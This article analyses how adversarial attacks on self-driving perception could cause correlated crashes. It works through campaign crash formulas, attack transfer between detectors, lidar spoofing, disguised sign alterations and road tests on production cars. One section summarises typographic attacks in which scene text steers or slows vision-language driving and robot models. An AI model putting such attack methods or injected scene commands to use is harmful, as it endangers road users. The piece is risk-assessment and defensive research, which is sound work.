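Two cars in the same fleet run one version of the perception software, so in this model they fail on exactly the same inputs. Cars from two companies are more like two versions, where θ(x) is the share of companies' perception stacks that a scene x would fool. A scene that is hard for one company is then more likely than average to be hard for another. Measuring how often attacks carry over between companies requires transfer experiments.

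The model also assumes that inputs arrive at random with fixed frequencies. An attacker violates this assumption by choosing the input. In the example above, if he could always present one of the hardest inputs, two versions would fail together one time in 100, about 1,700 times as often as in normal use, even though the programs themselves had not changed.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

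The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. The researchers rejected independence with far more than 99% confidence.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so coming from the same university did not explain the overlap. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory, but rounding makes it fail in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements.

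Knight and Leveson limit their conclusions. They studied one application, and students, some with professional experience, wrote the programs, which had at most about 1,000 lines. They write that several versions may still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than the independence calculation suggests. Their programs also differ from a perception network, which learns from examples and has no programmer to forget a case. But one of their explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, could apply equally to a network that has to recognise a half-hidden sign.

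Testing can make the overlap worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If two companies train and test their cars against the same published attacks, both will probably improve, but a larger share of their remaining weaknesses may be common to both.

### A good average with a bad year in it

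In the example fleet of 4,000 cars, ordinary driving causes 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one a year on average. For simplicity, let each fatal crash kill one person. If the crashes are independent, the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare and unrelated events. The probability of ten or more fatal crashes in one year is about 0.0000001, or once in 9 million years.

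Adding a 1% chance each year of an attack campaign that causes 20 fatal crashes raises the long-run average by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 crashes a year. This campaign is rarer and slightly larger than the earlier example of 16 deaths, and all the numbers are invented. The rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, still well within the target of one. But the probability of ten or more fatal crashes in a year rises to about 1%, or 90,000 times what it was.

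The same 0.2 crashes a year could arrive in other ways:

| Source of the extra crashes | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Chance of 10 or more in a year | Chance of 100 or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.0000001 | practically 0 |
| Unrelated crashes, 0.2 a year on average | 0.6 | 0.0000006 | practically 0 |
| 4% yearly chance of a campaign with 5 crashes | 0.6 | 0.00015 | practically 0 |
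| 1% yearly chance of a campaign with 20 crashes | 0.6 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% yearly chance of a campaign with 200 crashes | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last four fleets have the same average number of crashes, but no single measure of large losses can rank them. The fleet with a small chance of 200 crashes is one-tenth as likely as the fleet above it to have ten or more crashes, but far more likely to have a hundred or more.

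There are reasons to treat twenty deaths in one week as worse than twenty spread over a century. Twenty fatal crashes in a week could fill a city's emergency services, and they would probably take the whole fleet off the road, leaving people to drive themselves at a higher risk. A regulator could still reasonably count the deaths equally, in which case the average is the right measure and the table changes nothing, provided the average includes the campaigns. But that average depends on a 1% figure that no driving record can confirm.

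### How many crashes can one campaign cause?

The invented 20 crashes need some basis, and a simple formula gives one:

crashes = sites × passes per site per day × attack success × crashes per success × days.

A pass is one fleet car driving by an altered sign or other attack. Attack success is the share of passes that fool the car's perception, and crashes per success is the share of those successful attacks that end in a crash. The number of days is the response time. The formula is derived here from these definitions, and its result is an expected number, so it can be a fraction.

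Take one site with 300 passes a day, which is busier than the average of 55 in the example fleet's city. Let the attack succeed on 90% of passes, let one success in 1,000 lead to a crash, and let the company need three days to stop it. Then

1 × 300 × 0.9 × 0.001 × 3 = 0.81 crashes.

The attack fools cars 810 times in those three days, nearly always without a crash. If crashes are independent of each other once the attack is in place, there is a 56% chance of at least one crash.

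The expected number of crashes is proportional to each factor. With 25 such sites, it is about 20. With one site and a response time of 53 days, the time Waymo took to correct its cars' errors around school buses, it is about 14. These figures include crashes of any severity. If one crash in 100 is fatal, 20 fatal crashes would require 2,000 crashes, or about 100 sites that all stay active for 74 days, which would be a very large and persistent campaign. The 20 fatal crashes in the example are therefore plausible only if the attacker finds places where a fooled car is much more likely to kill someone, or if the company responds very slowly.

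The number of crashes per successful attack therefore matters a great deal, and random driving gives a more misleading value for it than for any other factor. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates collision rates by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error causes a collision, treating the two as independent. Using drone recordings of German motorways, it estimates that such situations make up 31% of driving time at 80 to 100 km/h and 12% above 130 km/h. Overall, about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision.

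The multiplication works when errors occur at random, because four out of five then happen when nothing is close in front of the car. An attacker who chooses a place where traffic regularly has to brake removes most of that protection, which by these figures could make a miss up to five times as harmful. The figures cover only cars following other cars on motorways, and the multiple could be larger where dangerous situations are normally rarer.

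A newer model, in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), simulates a car that moves between junctions and open road, at high or low speed, while hazards appear at random. In one experiment, the car initially overlooks one hazard in 1,000, and the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving is about 0.001. Overlooking hazards at high speed contributes more to this probability on open road than in junctions, so Popov and colleagues recommend improving perception on the open road first. Their model assumes that hazards occur independently of whether the car notices them. A deliberate attack breaks this independence, because the attacker can create a false object or hide a real one where accurate perception matters most.

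The factors in the campaign formula may also depend on each other. Multiplying their averages gives too low a result if the attack works best at the times of day when a mistake is most dangerous, the same problem as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The result can also be too high, because an attack that causes many crashes will probably end sooner. One site in the example produces a crash every 3.7 days on average, so a three-day response would often require the company to notice the fooled cars before any of them crashed. With 25 sites, the first crash would come after about four hours on average. It would alert the company to a problem, though the company would still have to work out the cause. An attacker who wants a long campaign may therefore do better with few sites and rare crashes.

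### Why an attack has no fixed rate per mile

Campaigns against one fleet's perception are too rare for an insurer or a regulator to simply estimate how often they happen and add them to the average. A single person's decision can take the number from zero to one. The method works for some crimes, such as burglary, where rates are fairly steady from year to year because many burglars make separate decisions and their individual changes of plan cancel out.

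Driving more miles also does not cause more attacks in the way that it causes more ordinary crashes. A fleet that doubles its mileage will meet about twice as many icy bends and careless drivers, but it may meet no more attackers than before, or many more if its size makes it a more attractive target. There is therefore no reason to expect the number of attacks per mile to stay the same from one year to the next.

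Attackers also adapt, as Schneier pointed out, and searching for a weakness raises their odds of success. Suppose one pattern in 1,000 would fool a car's software. Random wear on a sign would then produce a harmful pattern about one time in 1,000. An attacker who can privately test 5,000 random patterns on the same software has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and will put only that one on the road.

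A conditional claim does not require an estimate of how often attacks happen. The company could claim that if someone places an attack of a certain kind at one site with up to 300 passes a day, the expected number of crashes before the company stops it is below one. It can support each part of this claim separately. Its logs show how many of its cars pass a given point. It can stage attacks to measure how often they succeed, and run drills to measure its response time. The number of crashes per successful attack is harder to measure because the company cannot let cars hit people, so it has to estimate this from simulations, test tracks and records of similar mistakes.

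One can also work backwards from such a claim to find how often campaigns would have to happen to push the fleet's average above its target. The example fleet's target allows two fatal crashes a year, and ordinary driving causes one. If a campaign causes 20, the fleet exceeds its target only if campaigns happen more than once every 20 years on average. Nobody knows the true frequency, but people can sensibly discuss whether it is likely to be higher or lower than that. If a campaign causes 200 fatal crashes, the break-even frequency is once every 200 years, and that judgment is much harder to make with confidence.

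A conditional claim, like the staged tests behind it, covers only certain attacks. A company with excellent results against five known kinds of patch could still be helpless against a sixth. Its claim would be true but would give an attacker a reason to try a different kind of attack. The claim is most useful when it relies on a defense that does not depend on the attack method, such as a fast response to any unexplained cluster of mistakes at one place.

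### When harm grows faster than the number of cars

The campaign formula adds up separate crashes, so under it, doubling the number of fooled cars doubles the harm. It stops being accurate when cars block each other. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models what happens if hackers suddenly stop many cars where they are.

On a road with two lanes in the same direction, a single stopped car is a nuisance, because others can drive round it. Two stopped cars block the road if they are in different lanes and less than about 14 metres apart, measured along the road, since nobody can then weave between them. If n cars stop in each lane, there are n × n possible pairs. With q as the probability that a given pair is close enough, the probability of a blocked road is

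1 − (1 − q)ⁿ˙ⁿ,

where the exponent is n times n. On a one-kilometre stretch, q is about 0.028. One stopped car per lane blocks the road with a probability of about 3%, two per lane with 11%, three with 22%, six with 64% and twelve with 98%. At the low end, doubling the number of stopped cars makes a blockage almost four times as likely. With three lanes, it would be about eight times. The growth slows later because a road can only be blocked once.

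Vivek and colleagues checked the formula against simulated traffic and recorded positions of real cars, and it matched both closely. They applied it to the street map of Manhattan. With up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the network broke into separate pieces, and above 20 almost every road was blocked. Access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply once the network broke up. Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 30% of all vehicles in moderate traffic. In rush hour, stopping all the cars of one large manufacturer, about 10% of those registered, would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the network, and stopping those of two manufacturers would have a more than 95% chance.

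The example fleet is far too small for this. If all 4,000 cars stopped at once across its 10,000 miles of road, there would be one for every four kilometres, and the density needed in Manhattan is more than fifty times higher. Local trouble would take far fewer stopped cars, especially since robotaxis gather where the customers are. A single stopped car can block a one-lane street, and in one simulation 2,500 stopped cars left most of Manhattan connected but blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

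The model also assumes that cars stop at random places at the same moment, as they might after a hack or the failure of a central service, rather than after an attack on perception. An altered sign would stop cars one after another at the same spot, which could block that road with very few cars but leave the rest of the city unaffected.

Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing a city's connected cars among 20 separate networks, so that a hacker who breaks into one reaches only 5% of them. The chance that such a hack breaks up the street network would then be below 10%. Separate networks would not help against a perception attack if the cars on all of them ran the same perception stack.

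Crash statistics would also miss most of the damage in this scenario. A car that stops in its lane and hits nothing adds no crash to the fleet's record. If a patient dies because the blocked road delayed an ambulance, the death is not counted as a traffic death, and the company's rate per mile stays the same.

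## Laboratory and simulation experiments on attack transfer

The campaign formula uses one success rate for one fleet. But cars from several companies may pass the same altered sign, and each company keeps replacing its software. The number of cars an attack can fool therefore depends on how well it works on perception stacks other than the one the attacker used to develop it.

### Same release, new release, another maker

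An attacker who has fooled one car does not need an attack that transfers between models to fool another car running the same software release. The second car's images will differ slightly, so the useful experiments test the attack over repeated passes under varied conditions. Laboratory studies usually run these tests with one vehicle or one set of recorded images, so they leave out small differences between individual cars.

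If the company has installed a new release since the attacker practised, the attack has to transfer to a related but different network. Outside researchers can hardly test this, because companies do not normally publish their networks. The nearest substitute is a family of public object detectors such as YOLO, whose versions share a basic design, but the match is rough because separate teams wrote several of the versions.

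Another manufacturer's stack may differ in its sensors, training data and design. In most of the recent transfer experiments, researchers simulate these differences by developing an attack on one public model and testing it on a model of a different type.

### Early attacks, 2017 to 2023

The printed toaster patch of 2017 and the altered stop sign of 2018 showed that an attack could still work after being printed and viewed from different distances and angles. Both targeted classifiers, which identify the main object in a picture. A car also needs detectors, which locate each object in a scene. Researchers soon attacked those too, often by trying to hide pedestrians. In 2021 one group designed a 3D-printed object to evade detection by a camera and a lidar at the same time. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu later used that method in their tests for *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of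 Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually built each adversarial patch for a single model, and that these patches worked poorly on other models.

### Transfer between camera models

Zhu and colleagues trained one patch against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and then tested it on SSD, which they had not used in training. They measured the result by mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces them or reports objects that are not there. They used a plain grey patch as a control, since any patch hides part of the object behind it.

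| Detector | Score with grey patch | Score with trained patch | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 59% | 24% | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | 47% | 29% | Yes |
| SSD | 57% | 32% | No |

The unseen detector lost 25 percentage points, less than YOLOv5 but more than Faster R-CNN. Another patch, trained without YOLOv5, still lowered that detector's score to 28%. These figures come from digitally edited photographs. For printed patches, the paper shows examples of missed people and vehicles but gives no success rates.

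A patch can ruin a detector's score without making a car miss anyone. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a patch can make the detector draw several small boxes around one pedestrian, or a single box around the upper body, and either would still give the car a reason to brake. They therefore count an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image has no box touching them. This is a strict definition of a miss, but they put the patch on every person, so the attack has more chances to succeed in an image with several people.

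By this measure, a patch trained on YOLOv5 succeeded on 45% of images with YOLOv5 itself and on between 35% and 61% with seven other detectors. It did better on six of those seven than on YOLOv5. A detector's fragility can matter as much as its similarity to the model the patch was trained on.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much a software update might weaken an attack. A patch trained on YOLOv3 hid a person from YOLOv3 in 60% of images, from YOLOv4 in 37% and from YOLOv5 in 49%. If these were successive releases of one company's software, the attack would have worked less often on both later releases than on the original, but neither update would have stopped it. Real releases may have more in common than these detectors do, because a company tends to reuse its training data and methods, and that would help the attacker. But a company that knows about an attack can train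 the next release to resist it, which none of the YOLO teams was trying to do for this patch.

### Bird's-eye-view and sensor-fusion models

Many newer driving systems combine images from several cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view. Xie and colleagues tested such models on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. They prepared an attack on one model, BEVDet4D, and applied it to another, BEVFormer, which has a different type of network and a different way of using earlier images. BEVFormer's score fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for cars and from 0.13 to 0.03 for pedestrians.

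These drops are large, and the designs are quite different, but BEVFormer was already performing badly on the simulated scenes before the attack. The comparison also has no plain patch as a control, so some of the loss may come simply from covering part of each object.

The same researchers attacked DAL, a model that combines cameras with lidar. They had full knowledge of the model, so this did not test transfer. An attack on the cameras alone left DAL with a score of 0.20 for cars, whereas the same kind of attack had reduced the camera-only BEVDet4D to zero. When they added an object shaped to mislead the lidar, DAL also fell to zero. Xie and colleagues conclude that combining sensors gives limited protection. But the result of the camera-only attack is fairly encouraging, because the lidar seems to have preserved most of the model's ability until they attacked that too. They do not report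 DAL's score without an attack, so the exact loss is unknown.

A fusion model may also depend much more on one sensor than on the other. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* that delaying the lidar data by a single frame cut one car-detection score by up to 88.5%. An attacker would need access to the car's internal network to cause this delay.

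### Signs altered to look naturally worn

A strange pattern on a stop sign may attract attention, and a road crew may remove it. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed alterations that resemble the ordinary deterioration of an outdoor sign. They tested the alterations on two traffic-sign image collections and on physical signs, and report that the alterations misled recognition models and transferred from one model to another. The abstract gives no rates for either result, and the experiments tested sign-recognition networks, not a complete car.

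If such alterations work on real cars, they could lengthen the response time, because an engineer who inspects the sign after a missed stop might see only an old sign and blame the weather. The researchers also found that training on these examples made a model better at recognising signs with real damage, so a company has a reason to defend against them even if it expects no attack.

An attack that works on one kind of sign may not work on others. In a test reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), false stop signs made with image-generating software worked 82.2% of the time, but false Chinese speed limit signs made with the same software worked only 14.6% of the time.

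### Lidar spoofing at road speed

Until recently, tests of lidar spoofing took place at short range and low speed. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, list eight earlier experiments with physical equipment. None worked from more than 15 metres away, and the fastest approaching vehicle was moving at 5 km/h.

The researchers placed their own device beside a straight, flat private road, where it tracked an approaching car from about 110 metres. A person drove the car, which had a lidar on its roof, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The device was meant to hide a pedestrian standing near the lane. At 60 km/h it succeeded in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is about the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. The attack was not noticeably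 less effective at higher speeds.

The results depended on the type of lidar. Older lidars scan in a predictable pattern, so an attacker can insert false objects. Newer ones vary the timing of their laser pulses, which blocks that attack but does not stop an attacker from hiding real objects. Some newer models also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar checks the spacing of returning pulses to confirm they are its own.

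| Lidar | Generation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Older | False wall, car at 60 km/h | About 1,000 false points at 20–30 m |
| Livox Horizon | Newer | Hidden pedestrian, car at 60 km/h | At least 96% success down to 20 m |
| Hesai AT128 | Newer, with fingerprinting | Hidden pedestrian, car at 60 km/h | 100% beyond 40 m, 50% at 20–30 m |
| Hesai XT32 | Newer, with fingerprinting | Hidden parked car 12 m away, no movement | 98% success over 15 seconds |
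| Livox Mid-360 | Newer, with fingerprinting | Stationary test | All points removed within a 20° field |

The AT128 result at close range is hard to interpret because, even without an attack, the detection software found the pedestrian only about half the time at 20 to 40 metres. Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures.

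Each device tracks one lidar at a time, so it could attack cars one after another but not simultaneously. A car at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in six seconds, so the 300 daily passes at the busy site in the earlier example would occupy the device for only half an hour a day. An attacker would need several devices to attack several cars at once, or to defeat several lidars on one car, unless a single lidar covered the part of the scene he wanted to change. Sato and colleagues think such single-lidar coverage is common.

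*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's own beams, adding false objects to its data or hiding real ones. The researchers demonstrated the effects on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and built a simulation to test different arrangements. A mirror left by the road could affect every passing car whose lidar struck it at a suitable angle, without needing to track any of them. Pulse fingerprinting would probably not help, because the reflected pulses come from the car itself.

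Spoofing can also mislead a car about its own position. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), road experiments with ground vehicles produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three of the common lidar positioning methods tested. This is some evidence that the attack transfers between algorithms. Such attacks often failed in city streets, which have many distinctive features for a car to recognise. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues developed a version that works there. They also found a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with data from motion sensors most vehicles already carry.

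### Driving models that read text in the scene

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can describe a scene and reason about what to do. Because these models can read, a written message in the scene may influence them. Researchers call the deliberate use of such a message a typographic attack. Unlike a printed pattern, the message may need little or no tuning to a particular network, because any model that reads English can read it.

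*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, summarises the widest measurement, a benchmark called SCAM. Misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average, and computer-generated text had about the same effect as real handwriting. The weakness is therefore widespread, but a shared failure depends on whether the same messages fool different models, which the average does not show.

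Other studies examine attacks that do more than cause wrong labels. *CHAI* (2025) describes text in the scene that acts as a command and changes what a robot does. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) is about text that makes a model reason for too long, which could be dangerous in traffic even if the final answer is correct. It also cites work in which attacks transferred between differently trained vision-language models without the attacker having access to the target model.

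Nobody can convert the 26% into a failure rate for cars, because the risk depends on how a driving system uses a vision-language model. The risk is much higher if the model chooses every manoeuvre than if it gives only occasional advice and other software handles braking.

### Shared base models and suppliers

Two makers' stacks may have parts in common, although transfer experiments treat them as separate systems. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* and found that driving systems at every level reuse general-purpose vision models such as ResNet-50 and DINOv2. Developers usually start from such a model and train it further for their own task. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues believe the resulting model inherits the original's weaknesses along with its strengths.

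An attacker could then practise on the public base model and hope the weakness has survived the further training. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the review draws mainly on academic systems and companies rarely reveal which base models their cars use. A strict test would compare how well an attack transfers among several driving models built on the same base with how well it transfers to several built on other bases. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues were not designed to separate the effect of a common base from that of similar training data.

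If a supplier sells the same complete perception stack to three car makers, their cars count as a single fleet for this purpose, because an attack doesn't have to transfer between different models to work on all three brands. If the makers share only a sensor, such as a lidar, spoofing can still affect all of their cars, since it corrupts the measurements before any company's software receives them. Each company's software may respond differently, and another sensor may contradict the false data, but the attacker has to work out how to spoof the shared sensor only once. A software update may also be unable to fix a weakness in the lidar itself.

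An attack that works less often on a second company's cars can still add crashes. In the earlier example, one site with 300 passes a day and 90% attack success led to 0.81 expected crashes over three days. Suppose 300 cars from a second company also pass each day, and the attack works on them half as often. They add about 0.4 expected crashes, for a total of about 1.2. A limit on each company's own losses would not account for this combined total.

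### From a fooled model to a crash

Most of the laboratory rates cannot be used directly in the campaign formula, because they give the success rate on single images and the formula uses the share of passes on which the car is fooled. A car takes many images as it approaches an object, and its software compares them over time.

Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second and an attack has to hide a pedestrian for one full second. If the scans were independent, an attack that succeeds on 96% of scans would hide the pedestrian for the whole second about 66% of the time, and one that succeeds on 50% would do so about once in a thousand attempts. Successive scans are similar, so real attacks will probably have longer runs of both success and failure. Still, a patch that works on half of a set of unrelated photographs may work on far fewer than half of the occasions when a vehicle drives past it.

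When Xie and colleagues attacked only the latest image in a sequence, BEVDet4D still scored 0.15 for cars, but its score fell to zero when they attacked every image. A patch fixed to a vehicle or sign would normally appear in every image, so the more damaging case is also the realistic one, provided the patch works from all the angles involved.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers to find out what else must happen before a perception error causes a crash. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization, researchers had tested only 4 on systems that combine several sensors. A false object has to appear close to the car's path to cause hard braking, and the closer it is, the harder it is to fake. A missed or false traffic sign leads to a crash only in particular situations, such as when another car is crossing.

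Real driving software also contains ordinary features that happen to block some attacks. In one published attack, objects around a parked car made a prediction model expect the car to move. Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, does not run prediction on stationary objects, so the attack would fail there. A test on a simplified set of connected models would not reveal that failure.

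Software later in the pipeline can also make an error worse. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby vehicle from car to motorcycle for half a second. The tracking software discarded the car's history and started again, and for a moment the system had no prediction of where it would go, even though the vehicle was visible throughout.

Few studies follow an attack through to a vehicle failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues began with 9,748 search results and, after filtering by publication venue and relevance, built their classification from 21 papers. In one of the clearest examples of the whole sequence, Sato and colleagues had Autoware drive a small vehicle towards an inflatable mock car. The vehicle stopped seven metres short without an attack, but drove into the mock car during one. When they inserted a false wall instead, the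 vehicle stopped and remained stationary for as long as the attack lasted. The crash test ran at only 5 km/h for safety, and the vehicle relied solely on the older Velodyne lidar to detect objects.

Xie and colleagues also produced a crash in simulation. Their planning software accelerated to 16 metres per second unless the perception model reported an obstacle within 20 metres. The car ahead was travelling at half that speed, and once the attack hid that car, a collision was inevitable. They kept the planner this simple to isolate the effect of perception. Because the simulated car had no other safeguards, the result is an upper limit for the attack's effect on a commercial car.

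### Which attacks people are likely to use

An attack that works well in a laboratory may be too expensive or conspicuous for people to use. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of California report, scored the attacks published from 2017 to 2023 by how likely people are to use them in daily life. They discuss factors including cost, ease of use and how easily an attack escapes notice. Of eight types, the three highest-scoring were flat printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers that coat an object.

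The ranking is based on researchers' criteria because there were not enough real attacks to count. It covers only likelihood, so a type with a low score could still cause more harm when used. Anyone with the design for one of the three leading types can print more copies, put them up in many places and leave them there. This matters for a fleet because it increases both the number of sites and the number of days in the campaign formula.

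## Tests on production cars

Many cars on sale today have traffic sign recognition, which reads road signs and shows them on the dashboard. It uses the manufacturer's own camera and software, which outsiders can't inspect. A test on such a car therefore includes the processing that most laboratory experiments leave out. It also measures the share of passes on which an attack succeeds, which is an input to the campaign formula.

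### Early tests on single cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt by researchers at Harman, a car-electronics supplier, to fool a car's sign recognition. They altered speed limit signs using networks they had trained themselves, then drove a real car past them. They knew nothing about the car's software and could see only which sign the car displayed. They initially expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on an unfamiliar system, but report that the signs fooled the car consistently in real driving.

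Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, first attacked a system built on the public detector YOLOv5. In driving tests, three of their four kinds of attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two kinds, hiding a sign and making the car mistake it for some other sign, also worked on a new production car. Attacks meant to make the software see one particular sign transferred less well between models. Jia and colleagues explain that a hiding pattern only has to destroy the features of a sign, while a fake has to imitate them.

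These tests show that a printed pattern can fool a production car, but each used only one car. UC Irvine (2025) described the next study, by Wang and colleagues, as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands.

### Four car models and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. They focused on hiding attacks and chose the three published methods that had already worked in the physical world on detectors they were not built on. One came from Eykholt's group, which altered the stop sign in 2018, one from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), and one from Jia and colleagues. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models, the public detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and applied it to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

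Not every car reads both signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car. The researchers drove past the altered sign three times for each combination, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They counted the attack as a failure if the car displayed the sign.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded on all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. Both were against the stop-sign function of one car, which the paper calls C2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Jia and colleagues had reported success on a new car, but Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce it on their four models.

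The 6.67% figure is a misleading measure of the risk to any one fleet, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. One car model in four had a function that an attack could defeat every time. Three methods and two surrogates give six versions of an altered stop sign, so someone who tried all six on C2 would have found the two that worked. An attacker could borrow or rent a car to test them, as the researchers did.

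Six of the 90 runs succeeded, and they made up two complete sets of three. If success had been random from run to run, the chance of this pattern would be about one in 1.4 million. The result therefore seems to depend on how well an attack suits the car's software, and to change little when the pass is repeated. This supports the first step of the argument, that identical copies respond alike, although testing several cars of the same model would provide better evidence than repeated passes by one car.

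### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars store the signs they detect, a behavior the researchers call spatial memorization. They showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, and the car still registered the sign a minute later. The software keeps a sign's type and location until the car no longer needs to react to it, usually because the car has driven past. Of the four models, only C1 did not do this.

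In a car with spatial memorization, a single detection during the approach defeats a hiding attack, while a single false detection is enough for a fake sign to succeed. If an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, it works on half of the images. Yet in such a car, a hiding attack with this pattern would never succeed, and a fake sign would always succeed.

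More generally, let n be the number of chances the car has to detect the sign, and p the probability that the attack works at each one. If the chances are independent, hiding a sign succeeds with probability

pⁿ

and faking one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten chances, the results are:

| Success at each chance (p) | Hiding a sign for the whole pass | Faking a sign on the pass |
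|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | practically 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | practically 1 |

A fake that works at one chance in ten is therefore almost twice as likely to fool the car as a hiding attack that works at nine in ten. Wang and colleagues prove that hiding is never easier than faking at equal success rates, because an attack that works at every chance must also work at at least one.

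Real detections are not independent, because the car's camera captures the same pattern in much the same light from one moment to the next. If all ten chances always had the same outcome, they would count as one, and the probability of success would be 0.9 for hiding a sign with p = 0.9 and 0.1 for faking one with p = 0.1. Real cars probably fall between this case and independence. If the ten chances were worth three independent ones, the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. Correlation between detections therefore makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to fake one.

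Speed also affects how often a hiding attack succeeds. In Wang and colleagues' model, the number of chances a car gets to memorize a sign is the length of the approach divided by the distance the car travels in the shortest time it needs to memorize one. If the approach is 30 metres long and memorizing takes one second, a car travelling at 5 mph gets about 13 chances, and a hiding attack with p = 0.9 succeeds on 25% of passes. At 35 mph, the car gets about two chances, and the attack succeeds on 81% of passes. The slow tests may therefore have made the cars look more resistant to hiding attacks than they would be in normal traffic, although a higher speed could also change p.

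Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory. For hiding attacks designed with full knowledge of the target network, the average success rate fell from about 56% to about 7%. For hiding attacks transferred from another model, the recalculated average was about 13%. A hiding attack that works on more images than a fake from the same paper may still be much less likely to fool a car.

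Memory can't explain all the road results, though. None of the attacks worked on C1, which has no such memory. Two attacks hid the stop sign from C2 on every run, even though C2 has this memory. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack must succeed about 93% of the time at each one to hide the sign on half of all passes. C2's detector was probably unusually weak against those two patterns.

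### Fake signs on two production cars

If one false detection is enough, an attacker may do better to fake signs than to hide them. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests one such attack, DiffSign. The paper shares two authors with the four-car study. DiffSign produces a poster that looks like graffiti or an advertisement to people, but sign recognition software detects it as a particular traffic sign.

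Hiding attacks require a real sign to alter, and a routine inspection of that sign may reveal the change. A fake sign can go on a billboard or the back of a vehicle, which gives the attacker more choice of location and potentially more sites. The likely crashes also differ, since a car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, while a car that obeys a false 5 km/h limit on a fast road may brake so hard that the car behind hits it.

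The researchers tested two cars from leading brands, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. One of the cars does not recognize stop signs, so they mainly used a false 5 km/h limit and also tried a false "Children Crossing" sign. They made ten runs for each scenario while someone in the back seat watched the car's displays. Between runs, they drove the car away from the site until its system no longer retained the sign. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

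The researchers developed the attack on YOLOv5. To see how well it transferred, they also tried a false stop sign on seven other public detectors, using edited images for all seven and a printed poster for six.

| Detector | Printed poster, sunny day | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (used to develop the attack) | 92% | 82% |
| YOLOv3 | 94% | 93% |
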